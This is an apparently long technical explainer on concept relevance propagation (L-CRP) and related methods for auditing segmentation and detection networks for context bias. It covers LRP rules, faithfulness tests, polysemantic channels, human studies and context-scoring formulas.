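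Relevance can also make the purpose of a channel clearer. In an ImageNet classifier, some channels were relevant to the class "safe" in an image with a watermark. The images that activated these channels most suggested that they detected white strokes, while the images in which they were most relevant showed white strokes in written characters, which fits the watermark. For the class "puma", one of these channels helped to recognise whiskers instead. Reference images therefore have to be chosen separately for each class, because the same channel can detect part of the object in one class and an unwanted cue in another.

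Dreyer and colleagues use the same approach for detectors and segmentation models. They also crop and mask each reference image according to the channel's heatmap to show only the relevant part. This makes the common feature easier to see but removes the surrounding scene. A cropped image of a bar does not show whether it belongs to a fence or a window, so an auditor looking for context bias should view the whole image as well.

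The name of a concept is still a human guess. Achtibat and colleagues say that labels such as "red spot" and "black eyes" reflect their own reading of the images. The highest-ranked images may also be atypical, because they show the channel at its most relevant. It would be sensible to check the name against a random sample of images where the channel is moderately relevant.

### Starting points for masks and boxes

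A classifier has one score per class, so LRP has an obvious place to start. For a mask of class y, the 2023 version of L-CRP starts from the logits of y at the pixels where y wins:

R(p, q, c) = f(p, q, c), if c = y and y has the highest logit at pixel (p, q)

R(p, q, c) = 0, otherwise

Here f(p, q, c) is the logit of class c at that pixel. The total is the sum of the winning logits. If an image contains two buses, the total includes both, because semantic segmentation does not separate objects of the same class. The auditor can restrict the starting point to one bus or part of one. For example, Dreyer and colleagues show a separate explanation for a bus's wheels.

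For a detector, L-CRP starts from the class logit of the chosen box, as other gradient methods do, and sets all other outputs to zero.

The 2022 preprint used the same start for boxes but started masks from ones, giving every pixel in the mask equal weight. This can change how much relevance the context receives. For example, in a mask with two pixels, the first might have a logit of 10, of which the context supplies 1, and the second a logit of 1, of which the context supplies 0.8. If LRP starts from the logits, the context receives 1.8 of 11, or 16%. If it starts from ones, the context receives 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 of 2, or 45%.

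Starting from ones prevents a few very confident pixels from dominating the result, which helps because context may matter most where the logit is low. But it also makes the result depend on an arbitrary constant. Adding 1 to every class's logit doesn't change any probability or label, yet it reduces the context's portion at the second pixel from 0.8 to 0.4. If LRP starts from the logits and uses the basic rule, the bias absorbs the constant and the pixels' relevance stays the same. The 2023 start is sounder in this respect. An audit that compares models should use the same start for all of them.

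### Why the split reveals diluted context

In the earlier example with four object pixels and twelve context pixels, the context supplied 24% of the target score but appeared at only a tenth of the peak brightness. Suppose the model computes the logit at each object pixel by adding two channels. Channel A contains the part that comes from the object, 0.9 or 1.0, and channel B contains the part that comes from the context, 0.3.

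LRP starts from the four logits, which add up to 5.0, and assigns 3.8 of this total to channel A and 1.2 to channel B. The table shows the result of propagating each channel's relevance back to the image separately.

| | Summed map | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total relevance | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| End object pixel | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Middle object pixel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context pixel | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
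| Context pixel after rescaling to a peak of 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.0 |

Channel B's heatmap contains only the context, so rescaling it to its own peak shows all twelve context pixels at full brightness. These pixels have the same values in the summed map, but they are hard to see there because the object's larger values set the colour scale.

The last step back to the image is essential because only the heatmap in the image shows that channel B's information came from outside the object. Inside the network, the channel's relevance lies at the positions of the four object pixels, because the model uses the channel there to compute their logits. A map of the relevance at that layer would therefore show the object.

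Rescaling can also mislead, because a channel that supplies 0.1% of the score will look as bright as one that supplies 24%. Each heatmap therefore needs its channel's relevance beside it. The split helps only if the network represents the context in a few channels. If a hundred channels shared the 1.2 equally, each would carry 0.012, and an auditor who looked only at the most relevant channels would miss them all. To avoid this, the auditor can rank the channels by their relevance outside the object, or add up that relevance over all channels.

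The handling of biases also affects the heatmap. The second model in the earlier example ignored the context and added a constant 0.3 to each logit. If channel B held this constant, its relevance would again be 1.2, but the bias would absorb all of it and the heatmap would correctly be blank. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on transformers, mentions the option of sharing a bias's relevance equally among a neuron's inputs, which enforces strict conservation. If each neuron in channel B took all 16 pixels as inputs, the twelve context pixels would then receive 0.9 of the 1.2, although the model never used them. An auditor should find out how the software handles biases before treating faint background relevance as evidence.

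### The horse, the bus and the sheep

Dreyer and colleagues' main example is a horse beside a hurdle. The ordinary LRP heatmap shows only how relevant each pixel is overall. L-CRP finds a channel that they call "vertical bar", whose heatmap lies on the hurdle, so part of the evidence for the horse's mask came from outside the horse. Ranking the channels by activation would not have reliably found this channel, because the most active channels can belong to any object in the image, such as the horse's rider, or to something the model did not use.

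This finding is more specific than a bright region on the hurdle. It suggests that the model might also respond to fence posts or other upright bars, which an auditor can test. It does not show that the mask would fail without the hurdle, because the channel may contribute only a small part of the score.

The other two examples concern features of the objects themselves. DeepLabV3+ segments a bus, and the LRP heatmap covers the whole vehicle and closely resembles the mask. The two most relevant channels in a late layer respond to the wheels and to the combination of yellow and black typical of school buses. YOLOv5 detects a sheep, and the heatmap highlights the head and the middle of the body. The two most relevant channels here respond to bright fur and to a face seen from the front, with ears sticking out on both sides.

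The bus example shows that a shortcut can be part of the object itself rather than its context. A model that relies on yellow and black paint might do worse on a white bus. L-CRP can reveal this dependence, which a test that only edits the background would miss.

Each of these examples explains a single prediction, so they don't show how often the model uses the features. The bus and sheep examples also show only two channels, so a strong background channel could rank third and not be shown. L-CRP can produce hypotheses like these, but the auditor still has to test them on many images.

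### Choosing the layer and preparing the network

Later layers are usually the better place to start, because their channels tend to respond to more specific and recognisable things. But in a network with skip connections, some relevance bypasses the later layers. When Dreyer and colleagues switched off channels in their U-Net, the effect shrank towards the end of the encoder. They concluded that the network detects many of its features in earlier layers. Their U-Net had a mean IoU of only 35.1% on Cityscapes, so a better one might rely more on its deep layers.

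A simple check is to add up the relevance of all channels in the chosen layer and compare the sum with the starting total. A large shortfall means the missing relevance bypassed the layer or was absorbed by bias terms. The auditor should then include the channels on the skip connections or repeat the analysis at an earlier layer.

For their heatmaps, Dreyer and colleagues applied the z⁺ rule to all convolutional layers except the first. For YOLOv6, they used the γ rule instead because it gave stable heatmaps and was more faithful. In the first layer, they used a flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs, whatever their weights. This smooths the heatmap but can move a little relevance across the edge of the object, so for small objects the auditor may want to ignore a thin strip along the edge.

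Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel using averages recorded during training. A convolution followed by batch normalisation computes

y = g · (z − μ) / s + b

where z is the convolution's output and g, μ, s and b are fixed numbers once training is over. The same result comes from a single convolution whose weights are multiplied by g/s and whose bias is adjusted to match. Dreyer and colleagues merge the layers in this way before they run LRP and report that this can improve explanations considerably. Where a network adds the outputs of parallel branches, they insert a module that divides the relevance between the branches.

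Merging leaves the model's predictions unchanged but can change its explanations, so two auditors who prepare the same model differently may get different LRP heatmaps. They should therefore report the rules and merging steps along with their results.

L-CRP takes seconds per image, while masking methods take minutes because they repeat the prediction on many altered images. Each additional heatmap requires only another partial backward pass. Collecting reference images takes longer because the auditor has to compute channel relevance across a whole dataset, but only once per model. However, L-CRP requires full access to the network's weights and internal values.

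### Transformers

Dreyer and colleagues tested L-CRP only on convolutional networks, but many current segmentation and detection models are transformers. In SAM 3, for example, the encoder and decoder are both transformers (*SAM 3*, 2025). The decoder contains learned object queries, which are lists of numbers that it updates with information from the whole image to find individual objects.

The usual LRP rules do not fit the attention layers of such models. Attention computes

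O = A · V, with A = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d)

Each token is a small patch of the image. V holds the content of each token, and A determines how much each token's output draws on every other token. Q and K, which determine A, also come from the image, and d is a fixed number. A convolution multiplies its input by fixed weights, but in attention both factors, A and V, depend on the image, so there is no fixed weight by which to divide the relevance.

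AttnLRP provides new rules for these operations. For the product A · V, each factor receives half of the relevance. If a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 produce an output of 2 with a relevance of 2, each gets 1. For the softmax, the rule is

R_i = x_i · (R_i′ − s_i Σ_j R_j′)

where x_i is an input of the softmax, s_i is the matching output and R′ is the relevance that arrives at the outputs. This rule lets some relevance disappear, as a bias does. The softmax of N zeros is 1/N for every entry, so part of its output does not come from the input.

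AttnLRP also computes the relevance of individual neurons, which CRP needs for its ranking. For an image model, an auditor could sum a neuron's relevance over all tokens, just as CRP sums a channel's relevance over all positions. The last step back to the image would matter even more than in a convolutional network, because attention can bring information to a token from anywhere in the image.

However, Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on language models and vision transformers for classification. Chefer, Gur and Wolf included LRP-based heatmaps in a 2021 comparison on DETR, a transformer detector, but no one appears to have published a CRP analysis of DETR or of the transformer segmentation models SegFormer and SAM. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*, the documentation for AttnLRP's library, LXT, covers language models and vision transformers. It also states that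 LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, which matters to a commercial auditor.

More recent work makes an extension easier but does not carry it out. Lee and Millan Arias (2025) point out in *Always Keep Your Promises* that AttnLRP's library needs a specially adapted copy of every model it supports. Their alternative, DynamicLRP, defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, which software can combine to produce an explanation for almost any network. The rules covered 99.92% of the operations in 15 models, none of which was a detector or a segmentation model. Coverage shows that the procedure can run, but it does not show that the resulting maps are faithful.

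Lee and Millan Arias did test faithfulness on a vision transformer for classification. They measured the gap between two removal curves, as Brioso and colleagues did. DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46, while multiplying the input by its gradient scored about 0, no better than a random map. Specialised rules therefore seem to make a large difference in transformers.

But in this test, DynamicLRP sent relevance only through V and skipped the softmax. The resulting map omits anything that influenced the prediction by changing where the model attends. Context could influence predictions this way, for instance if a road makes the model attend to the objects on it. An audit for context bias should therefore include the path through the softmax, or at least compare results with and without it.

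Researchers also disagree about where the relevance in a vision transformer should end up. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) adds the relevance that flows through positional encodings, the numbers that represent each patch's position. The relevance from these encodings alone spreads over the whole object, while AttnLRP's relevance concentrates on a few patches. *Revisiting LRP* tests its maps partly by how well they match the object's outline. Like the pointing game, this test provides poor evidence for a context audit.

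Work from 2026 has not closed the gap. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies AttnLRP's rules to language models that also take other inputs, such as images. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), an August review, stresses that relevance in a transformer must pass through attention and residual connections, and that an earlier method for this requires careful bookkeeping in every component.

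SAM 3 might be a good model to try first, since its decoder uses standard attention instead of the specialised forms in other recent detectors. Its text prompt would receive part of the relevance, so the pixels would account for only part of the score. Anyone who adapts L-CRP to such a model should first test the result by switching off the neurons that L-CRP ranks highest. If this changes the prediction no more than switching off random neurons does, the heatmaps are not worth interpreting.

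## Checking that concept explanations are faithful and readable

Dreyer and colleagues ran a test they call concept flipping on their four convolutional networks, to check whether a prediction depends on the channels that an explanation ranks highest. They also measured how readable each ranking is, because a faithful ranking can still be too long or too noisy for a person to use.

### Concept flipping and concept insertion

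Concept flipping has four steps:

1. Choose a prediction and a layer, and rank the layer's channels by relevance.
2. Set the highest-ranked channel to zero at every position, run the rest of the network and record the change in the output. For a detector, this is the change in the box's class logit. For a segmentation model, it is the average change in the mask's logits.
3. Set the next channel to zero as well, and continue until the whole layer is blank.
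4. Plot the change against the share of channels removed, and measure the area over the curve.

Concept insertion starts with a blank layer, restores the channels in the same order and measures the area under the curve. A higher score is better in both tests. Dreyer and colleagues used 100 random predictions per model, repeated the tests in about 20 layers and averaged the results.

All rankings end with the same blank layer, so the score depends on how early the logit falls. Suppose a photograph shows a horse and its rider in front of a hurdle. The "horse" logit is 5.0, and the layer has four channels.

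| Channel | Activation | Contribution to "horse" |
|---|---|---|
| Rider's helmet | 9 | 0 |
| Sky | 5 | 0.5 |
| Mane | 4 | 3.0 |
| Vertical bar | 2 | 1.5 |

Removing the channels in order of contribution lowers the logit by a total of 3.0, then 4.5, 5.0 and 5.0, an average of about 4.4. Removing them in order of activation lowers it by a total of 0, then 0.5, 3.5 and 5.0, an average of 2.25. If the plot's horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, the area over each curve is roughly the average drop.

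Activation does badly here because, as in the earlier hurdle example, the most active channel responds to the rider and doesn't help label the horse. The difference should be smaller in photographs with only one object, because more of the active channels then respond to the object the auditor wants to explain.

The table gives some of Dreyer and colleagues' results from the 2023 version of their paper. The last two columns concern readability.

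| Ranking | Flipping, U-Net | Flipping, DeepLabV3+ | Flipping, YOLOv5 | Variation, U-Net | Channels for 80%, U-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, ε rule | 4.54 | 3.25 | 2.43 | 0.84% | 26.5% |
| LRP, γ rule | 4.51 | 2.78 | 2.07 | 0.72% | 22.2% |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 4.24 | 2.52 | 1.89 | 0.48% | 26.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 4.41 | 3.79 | 1.81 | 0.81% | 27.1% |
| Activation | 2.83 | 2.10 | 1.49 | 0.28% | 61.4% |

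Activation has the lowest flipping score on every model, including YOLOv6, which is good evidence against using it to rank channels. The order of the other methods is less certain. The ε rule scores highest on U-Net and both YOLO models, while Grad-CAM scores highest on DeepLabV3+. On U-Net, the four methods other than activation are within 0.3 of each other, and the table of averages gives no margins of error. In Dreyer and colleagues' 2022 preprint, however, the ε rule had the lowest U-Net score of the three LRP rules.

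The scores are comparable only within a column because they are in units of the model's logits, which can be larger for one model than for another. U-Net's higher scores therefore don't mean that its explanations are more faithful.

An average over the whole curve can also hide differences that matter to an auditor. Dreyer and colleagues found that the ε rule, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient often produce the steepest initial fall, while the γ and z⁺ rules often do better after many channels have been switched off. They attribute this to gradients accurately measuring sensitivity to small changes, while the γ and z⁺ rules filter out noise. An auditor who plans to switch off three suspect channels should therefore look at the start of the curve.

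### How much there is to read

Dreyer and colleagues measured readability in two ways. One is the variation of the explanations within a class. They rescale each prediction's channel attributions so that the absolute values add up to 1, then calculate

σ_t = (1/n_c) Σ_j √( Σ_i (R_j(x_i) − R̄_j)² / (n_s − 1) )

where R_j(x_i) is the attribution of channel j in image i, R̄_j is its average over the n_s images of class t, and n_c is the number of channels. This is the standard deviation of each channel's share, averaged over all channels. If a channel's share is 2%, 3% and 4% in three images of horses, its standard deviation is 1 percentage point. Dreyer and colleagues treat low variation as a sign that the explanations contain little noise.

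The other measure is the share of channels a person has to study to cover 80% of the attribution. On U-Net, this is 22.2% with the γ rule and 61.4% with activation, which spreads its scores more evenly. Even the lower shares can mean studying many channels, since the 18.1% needed with the γ rule on YOLOv6 would be about 93 channels in a layer of 512.

Activation has the lowest variation on all four models and the worst faithfulness, so low variation is not enough to make an explanation good. A method that gave every channel the same share in every image would have a variation of 0 and explain nothing. High variation can also reflect real differences in what the model uses. If a model uses waves to find people on a beach and furniture to find them in a living room, its explanations should differ between the two scenes. That difference is useful in a context audit, but it raises the measured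 variation just as noise would.

Dreyer and colleagues favour the γ rule as a compromise. On U-Net, it needs the fewest channels, and its flipping score is almost as high as the ε rule's. Its variation is also lower than the ε rule's on all four models. The case is weaker for DeepLabV3+, where its flipping score is 27% below Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM also needs fewer channels than the γ rule on every model except U-Net. The γ rule is a reasonable default, but running the flipping test on the model under audit would be better than relying on an average from other networks.

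A common alternative is to use the ε rule in the later layers and a more stable rule in the earlier ones. Dreyer and colleagues warn in their preprint that this may not give stable concept explanations, because the ε rule was also noisy in some of U-Net's later layers.

### Zeroed channels and unfamiliar states

Zeroing channels can put a network in a state it never encountered during training. After a ReLU, a single channel often outputs zero where its feature is absent, but the mane and muzzle channels are rarely zero while the hoof channels are active. The logit might fall because later layers handle this combination badly, even if the zeroed channels carried little evidence. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) acknowledges a similar problem with covering parts of an image.

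This objection affects the size of the scores more than the comparison between methods, since the test zeroes channels in the same way for every method. Zeroing could still favour a method that happens to rank the most disruptive channels first. Concept insertion is a partial check on this, because its early steps take place in a nearly blank layer, while the early steps of flipping leave most of the layer intact. The same method leads both tests on U-Net, DeepLabV3+ and YOLOv5. But on YOLOv6, the ε rule leads the flipping test and scores only 1.42 on insertion, behind the γ rule at 1.72 and the z⁺ rule at 1.66.

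A less disruptive edit would replace a channel with its average over many images. Binder and colleagues did something similar in their image tests, replacing each region with a blurred copy instead of a blank. Another remedy, ROAR, retrains the model from scratch on the altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar. But a retrained model may learn to use other features, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what the original model relied on.

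### Rules that barely depend on the class

A more fundamental criticism concerns the z⁺ rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, showed that its heatmaps can be almost the same whichever class an auditor asks about. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, so each layer passes relevance back through a matrix of non-negative fractions. The full backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the product approaches a matrix C of rank one:

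C = c uᵀ, so C v = (uᵀ v) · c

Here v is the relevance at the output, and c and u are vectors that are fixed for a given image. The result is a multiple of c for any v, so the choice of class changes only the scale of the result. This difference disappears when the software rescales the heatmap.

Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first sends 80% of its relevance to input 1 and 20% to input 2, while the second sends 30% to input 1 and 70% to input 2. An explanation of "horse" starts with all its relevance on the first neuron, and an explanation of "cow" starts with all its relevance on the second. After one layer, input 1 has 0.80 of the relevance for "horse" and 0.30 for "cow". After two layers, the values are 0.70 and 0.45. After ten, they are 0.600 and 0.599, so the two explanations are nearly identical.

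Sixt and colleagues found the same effect in real classifiers. They used the z⁺ rule to explain VGG-16's scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the two maps were nearly indistinguishable. They then compared maps for the correct class with maps for a random class on 200 ImageNet images. Methods that converge in this way had an SSIM close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. The basic LRP rule did not converge because it retains negative relevance, and the ε rule matches it when ε is tiny. The γ rule also retains some negative relevance, so it should lose class information more slowly, though this is an inference.

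Dreyer and colleagues' results are consistent with this criticism. The z⁺ rule has the lowest flipping score of the three LRP rules on all four models, though it still does much better than activation. Ranking channels in a late layer takes only a few backward steps, so convergence has fewer steps in which to occur. The concept-specific heatmaps, most of which Dreyer and colleagues computed with the z⁺ rule, are more vulnerable to convergence because they continue through all the earlier layers to the image.

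Convolutions reduce the problem, because each filter passes relevance only to nearby positions. Sixt and colleagues used the basic rule in the dense layers and a rule like z⁺ in the convolutional layers, and found that changing the class altered the brightness of whole regions but not the details within them. If L-CRP behaves the same way, a heatmap for the "vertical bar" channel can correctly highlight the hurdle while its fine details show only what the early layers respond to.

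This fault is easy to miss in segmentation because the heatmaps for "horse" and "road" start from different pixels, so they differ even if the rule ignores the class. A better test is to compare heatmaps for "horse" and "cow" that start from the same pixels, or heatmaps for two class scores of the same box. If the two heatmaps match, they can't explain why the model chose one label over the other.

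Binder and colleagues, who include two of L-CRP's developers, defend LRP against the related check with random weights, in the version that starts with a network's last layers. They make three points:

- Noisy maps do well on the test whether or not they are informative, because two patterns of random noise have a low SSIM.
- Features that the unchanged early layers ignore should stay dark after randomisation, so a faithful map should change only to a limited extent. In their VGG-16 example, a lake surface and grass remained irrelevant.
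- Several LRP variants predicted the effect of covering parts of an image better than the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients did.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by randomisation alone, but they do not remove the concern about class, because Sixt and colleagues' comparison of the cat and the dog keeps the weights fixed and changes only the class being explained. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) repeats their account of the z⁺ rule and says that such methods still lack sufficient theoretical guarantees. For a context audit, it seems best to use the ε or γ rule, or at least to check that any finding made with the z⁺ rule also holds with one of them.

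### Channels that mix features

L-CRP treats each channel as one concept, but a channel can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. *ESSI* (2026), which studies features in a vision model, describes this as the usual case for a network's hidden units. *PURE* (2024) points out that a polysemantic channel's reference images can be ambiguous, and that one feature can dominate them so strongly that people overlook another. A channel whose reference images all show manes could therefore also respond to hurdles.

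Suppose a layer stores the strength of two features, w for wheels and g for grass, in two channels:

A₁ = w + g, A₂ = w − g

If w is 3 and g is 1, the channels have values of 4 and 2, and both mix wheels and grass. Setting A₁ to zero leaves 0 and 2, which corresponds to w = 1 and g = −1. The edit has weakened the wheels and produced a negative amount of grass, which no photograph could contain. Mixed channels can therefore also worsen the problem of unfamiliar states.

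L-CRP's concept-specific heatmaps and class-specific reference images separate two features that lie in different places or matter to different classes. They do not help when both features support the same class and overlap in the image.

A feature can also be spread over several channels, so zeroing one may change little because the others still carry it. But similar channels aren't necessarily redundant, as Achtibat and colleagues found with the button channels, so an auditor should zero them both together and one at a time.

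### Directions, prototypes and sparse autoencoders

In the example with wheels and grass, half the sum of the two channels recovers w, and half their difference recovers g. Each combination is a direction in the layer's activation space. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a wider shift in research from single neurons to directions like these. Dreyer and colleagues say L-CRP could easily be extended to directions, but their experiments use channels.

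Some methods learn a direction from labelled examples. Net2Vec, one of the two methods in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025), uses images in which people have marked a concept to find channel weights that separate the marked positions from the rest. It also applies to object detectors. However, the auditor has to know the concept in advance, as in the object-removal test. The learned direction can also have a background bias, which is the paper's subject and a further risk for a context audit.

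Other methods find directions without predefined concepts. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports that its learned concept detectors "appear to be monosemantic", meaning that each responds to one concept, although several detectors sometimes respond to the same concept. The apparent monosemanticity is encouraging, but it is judged by looking at example images, and people doing this can mistake a channel that responds to several concepts for one that responds to a single concept.

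Sparse autoencoders are another option. They are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations x as a much longer list of features z, most of them zero, and then reconstruct x from that list. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

where x̂ is the reconstruction, S(z) measures how many features are active or how strong they are, and λ sets the penalty for using them. Because each image can use only a few features, the hope is that each will stand for one thing. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies this method to vision transformers and stresses that researchers should test the features by changing them and observing the model.

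It is unclear how well sparse autoencoders achieve this. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) notes that common training measures do not directly show whether the features match meaningful concepts. The reconstruction is also imperfect, and no feature will represent a weak background cue that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The auditor should therefore replace x with x̂ in the model and check that the masks or boxes stay the same, both on images with the usual background and on images without it.

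*SegCompass* (2026) builds a sparse autoencoder into a segmentation model. The model takes an image and a text instruction, generates written reasoning about them, and passes its internal activations through the autoencoder. It then selects some of the resulting concepts and uses them to produce the mask. Because the concepts are part of this model, the method does not provide a way to audit an already trained segmentation model.

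*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026), the closest recent successor to L-CRP, uses prototypes to explain PIDNet, which segments flooded areas, and a YOLOv6 model that detects cars. It lists the relevance of every channel for each training prediction and clusters similar lists. The centre of each cluster is a prototype, which represents one typical way of reaching a prediction. A new prediction that lies far from every prototype uses an unusual combination of channels.

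Prototypes are still made of channels, so they do not separate channels that respond to more than one concept. They may make such channels easier to interpret, because a channel that responds to both grass and wheels means something different alongside channels for tyres than alongside channels for leaves. But an auditor can't treat closeness to a prototype as a sign of safety, because if most training images of cars show roads and the model relies on the roads, that shortcut will have its own prototype.

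PURE addresses the mixed-channel objection more directly by separating a neuron's roles according to the lower-level circuits that feed it. In a detector, a channel might respond to a dog through earlier channels for fur and to a carpet through those for woven texture. L-CRP already traces relevance back to earlier layers, so the two methods should work well together.

These approaches answer the objection in principle, but there is little evidence from existing segmentation models and detectors. No published study appears to compare how well channels, learned directions and sparse features reveal a known context bias. Until one does, it is safer to describe a finding as "channel 173 responds to this and supports that label" than to say the model has a concept of dogs.

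### How people interpret the explanations

Even with pure features, people have to interpret the reference images. Achtibat and colleagues tested whether non-experts could use Concept Relevance Propagation to detect a shortcut in an image classifier. They fine-tuned two VGG-16 networks, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations of both networks' predictions for images with a border and had to decide whether the border had affected each prediction.

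The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk in September 2022 and randomly assigned 25 people to each of five explanation methods. The table shows how often participants were right when the border mattered and when it did not, for the three methods whose results are in the main paper.

| Explanation | Border mattered | Border did not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Relevance Propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |
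| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. Concept Relevance Propagation was also significantly more accurate than the other two methods, LRP and SHAP. Achtibat and colleagues chose group sizes that would make such differences significant, so the size of the advantage is more informative than the significance test. Concept Relevance Propagation's advantage over Grad-CAM is large, averaging about 17 points across the two columns.

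People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who saw Integrated Gradients performed close to chance but reported the highest confidence, about 77%, compared with 76% for Concept Relevance Propagation. Participants also rated the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and LRP the clearest and the concept explanations the least clear. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose a method by asking users which explanation they prefer.

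The study supports using concept explanations to check a suspected cue, but is weaker evidence that they reveal an unknown one. The participants knew to suspect the border, whereas an auditor often has no such hint. A border is also easier to recognise than grass or water, which belong in many photographs. Even with these advantages, people who saw the concept explanations wrongly blamed the border in 27% of the cases where it had no effect. The task was classification, and there appears to be no similar study of L-CRP on masks or boxes.

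*When more precision is worse* gives a further reason for caution, because it tested whether people object to an irrelevant background. Participants saw a simulated AI classify images of people trespassing on railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each explanation was a set of similar images in which the features the AI used, such as the person's distance from the tracks, stayed the same while other features varied.

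Participants rated the AI more favourably when the sets retained relevant features. They generally did not mind when the sets retained the irrelevant background, and sometimes preferred it, possibly because photographs with the same background look more consistent. An auditor looking through reference images could make the same mistake and accept a channel as a good horse channel when its images all show a horse beside a hurdle. Measuring how much of the channel's attribution falls outside the horse would make this error less likely.

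## Scoring how much each concept uses the background

Dreyer and colleagues propose a context score to measure how much each concept uses the background. They calculate it from the concept's heatmaps and the known position of the object. To check the score, they alter the background and measure how much the concept's relevance changes.

### The context score

The context score of concept i is the fraction of its positive attribution that falls outside the object, averaged over n images:

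C_i = (1/n) Σ_j [ Σ_(p,q) a⁺_i(p, q, x_j) · m̄(p, q, x_j) / Σ_(p,q) a⁺_i(p, q, x_j) ]

Here x_j is one of the images, and a⁺_i(p, q, x_j) is the concept's attribution at pixel (p, q), with negative values set to zero. The factor m̄ is 1 outside the object and 0 on it, so the numerator adds up the positive attribution in the context and the denominator adds up all of it. A score of 0 means the concept uses only the object, and 1 means it uses only the context. Dreyer and colleagues locate the object with the annotators' masks for segmentation models and with boxes for detectors.

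The formula works with any map that gives the concept a value at each position. It can use L-CRP's concept-specific heatmaps, which have the same resolution as the image, or maps of the channel's activation or relevance inside the network. For maps inside the network, Dreyer and colleagues resize the mask or box to match the layer.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which concerns medical images, also calculates the share of attribution outside the annotators' mask, but treats it as noise in the map. A high share can mean that the model uses the surroundings or that the map is wrong, and the share alone isn't enough to tell which.

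### Background sensitivity

Dreyer and colleagues' check compares a concept's relevance before and after they alter the background:

S_i = Σ_j w_j · |R_i(x_j) − R_i(x̃_j)| / max( |R_i(x_j)|, |R_i(x̃_j)| )

w_j = |R_i(x_j)| / Σ_k |R_i(x_k)|

R_i(x_j) is the concept's relevance in the original image, and x̃_j is the same image with an altered background. The fraction is the change in relevance divided by the larger of the two values, so a rise counts as much as a fall. The weights w_j add up to 1 and are larger for images in which the concept was originally more relevant.

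The table works through both formulas for a concept in two images.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive attribution outside the object | 25% | 75% | C = 0.50 |
| Relevance, original background | 4.0 | 4.0 | |
| Relevance, altered background | 3.2 | 1.2 | |
| Relative change | 0.20 | 0.70 | S = 0.45 |

If the alteration had removed exactly the attribution from the background, the relevance would have fallen to 3.0 and 1.0, and the two scores would have been equal. A good context score should therefore rise and fall with the sensitivity and also be close to it in value.

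The weights can make the two scores differ. Suppose the concept's relevance in image 2 had been 1.0 and had fallen to 0.3. The relative change would still be 0.70, but image 2's weight would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and S would be 0.30. C would stay at 0.50 because it counts every image equally. Weighting C the same way would give 0.35. Dreyer and colleagues' 2022 preprint used equal weights for both scores, while the 2023 version weights only the sensitivity. An auditor who wants to compare the two scores for a single concept should use the same weights for both.

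Sensitivity stays between 0 and 1 only if the relevance keeps its sign. For example, if relevance changes from 2 to −2, the sensitivity is 2. Such sign changes can happen with the ε and γ rules, which keep negative relevance.

### How well the two scores agree

Dreyer and colleagues altered the backgrounds of 60 randomly chosen detections in eight ways, using grey noise, coloured noise, plain grey and a random colour, each at full strength and blended half and half with the original. For the context scores, they took the 50 most relevant concepts of each class and, for each concept, the 15 detections in which it was most relevant. They did this in three layers of each of their four convolutional networks.

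They then calculated the correlation between C and S, and the root mean square deviation (RMSD), which measures the typical gap between them over m concepts:

RMSD = √( (1/m) Σ_i (C_i − S_i)² )

The table shows the results for six kinds of map. The RMSD values are in percentage points.

| Map | Correlation | RMSD, U-Net | RMSD, DeepLabV3+ | RMSD, YOLOv5 | RMSD, YOLOv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-CRP heatmap | 69.4% | 19.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
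| LRP relevance inside the network | 66.8% | 21.2 | 19.4 | 21.9 | 16.9 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 43.0% | 27.2 | 19.3 | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM | 40.1% | 25.9 | 19.9 | 28.9 | 23.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 27.8 | 24.1 | 25.9 | 23.1 |
| Activation | 65.1% | 47.6 | 35.5 | 37.7 | 41.4 |

L-CRP has the highest correlation and the lowest RMSD on every model. Its advantage over relevance inside the network is clear on YOLOv5 but small on the other three models, so a score that stops at the chosen layer and takes less compute may often be good enough. L-CRP's correlation is only 4.3 points higher than activation's, and the table gives no margins of error. However, in the preprint's separate results for each model, L-CRP's correlation is higher than activation's on all four, by 0.05 to 0.09.

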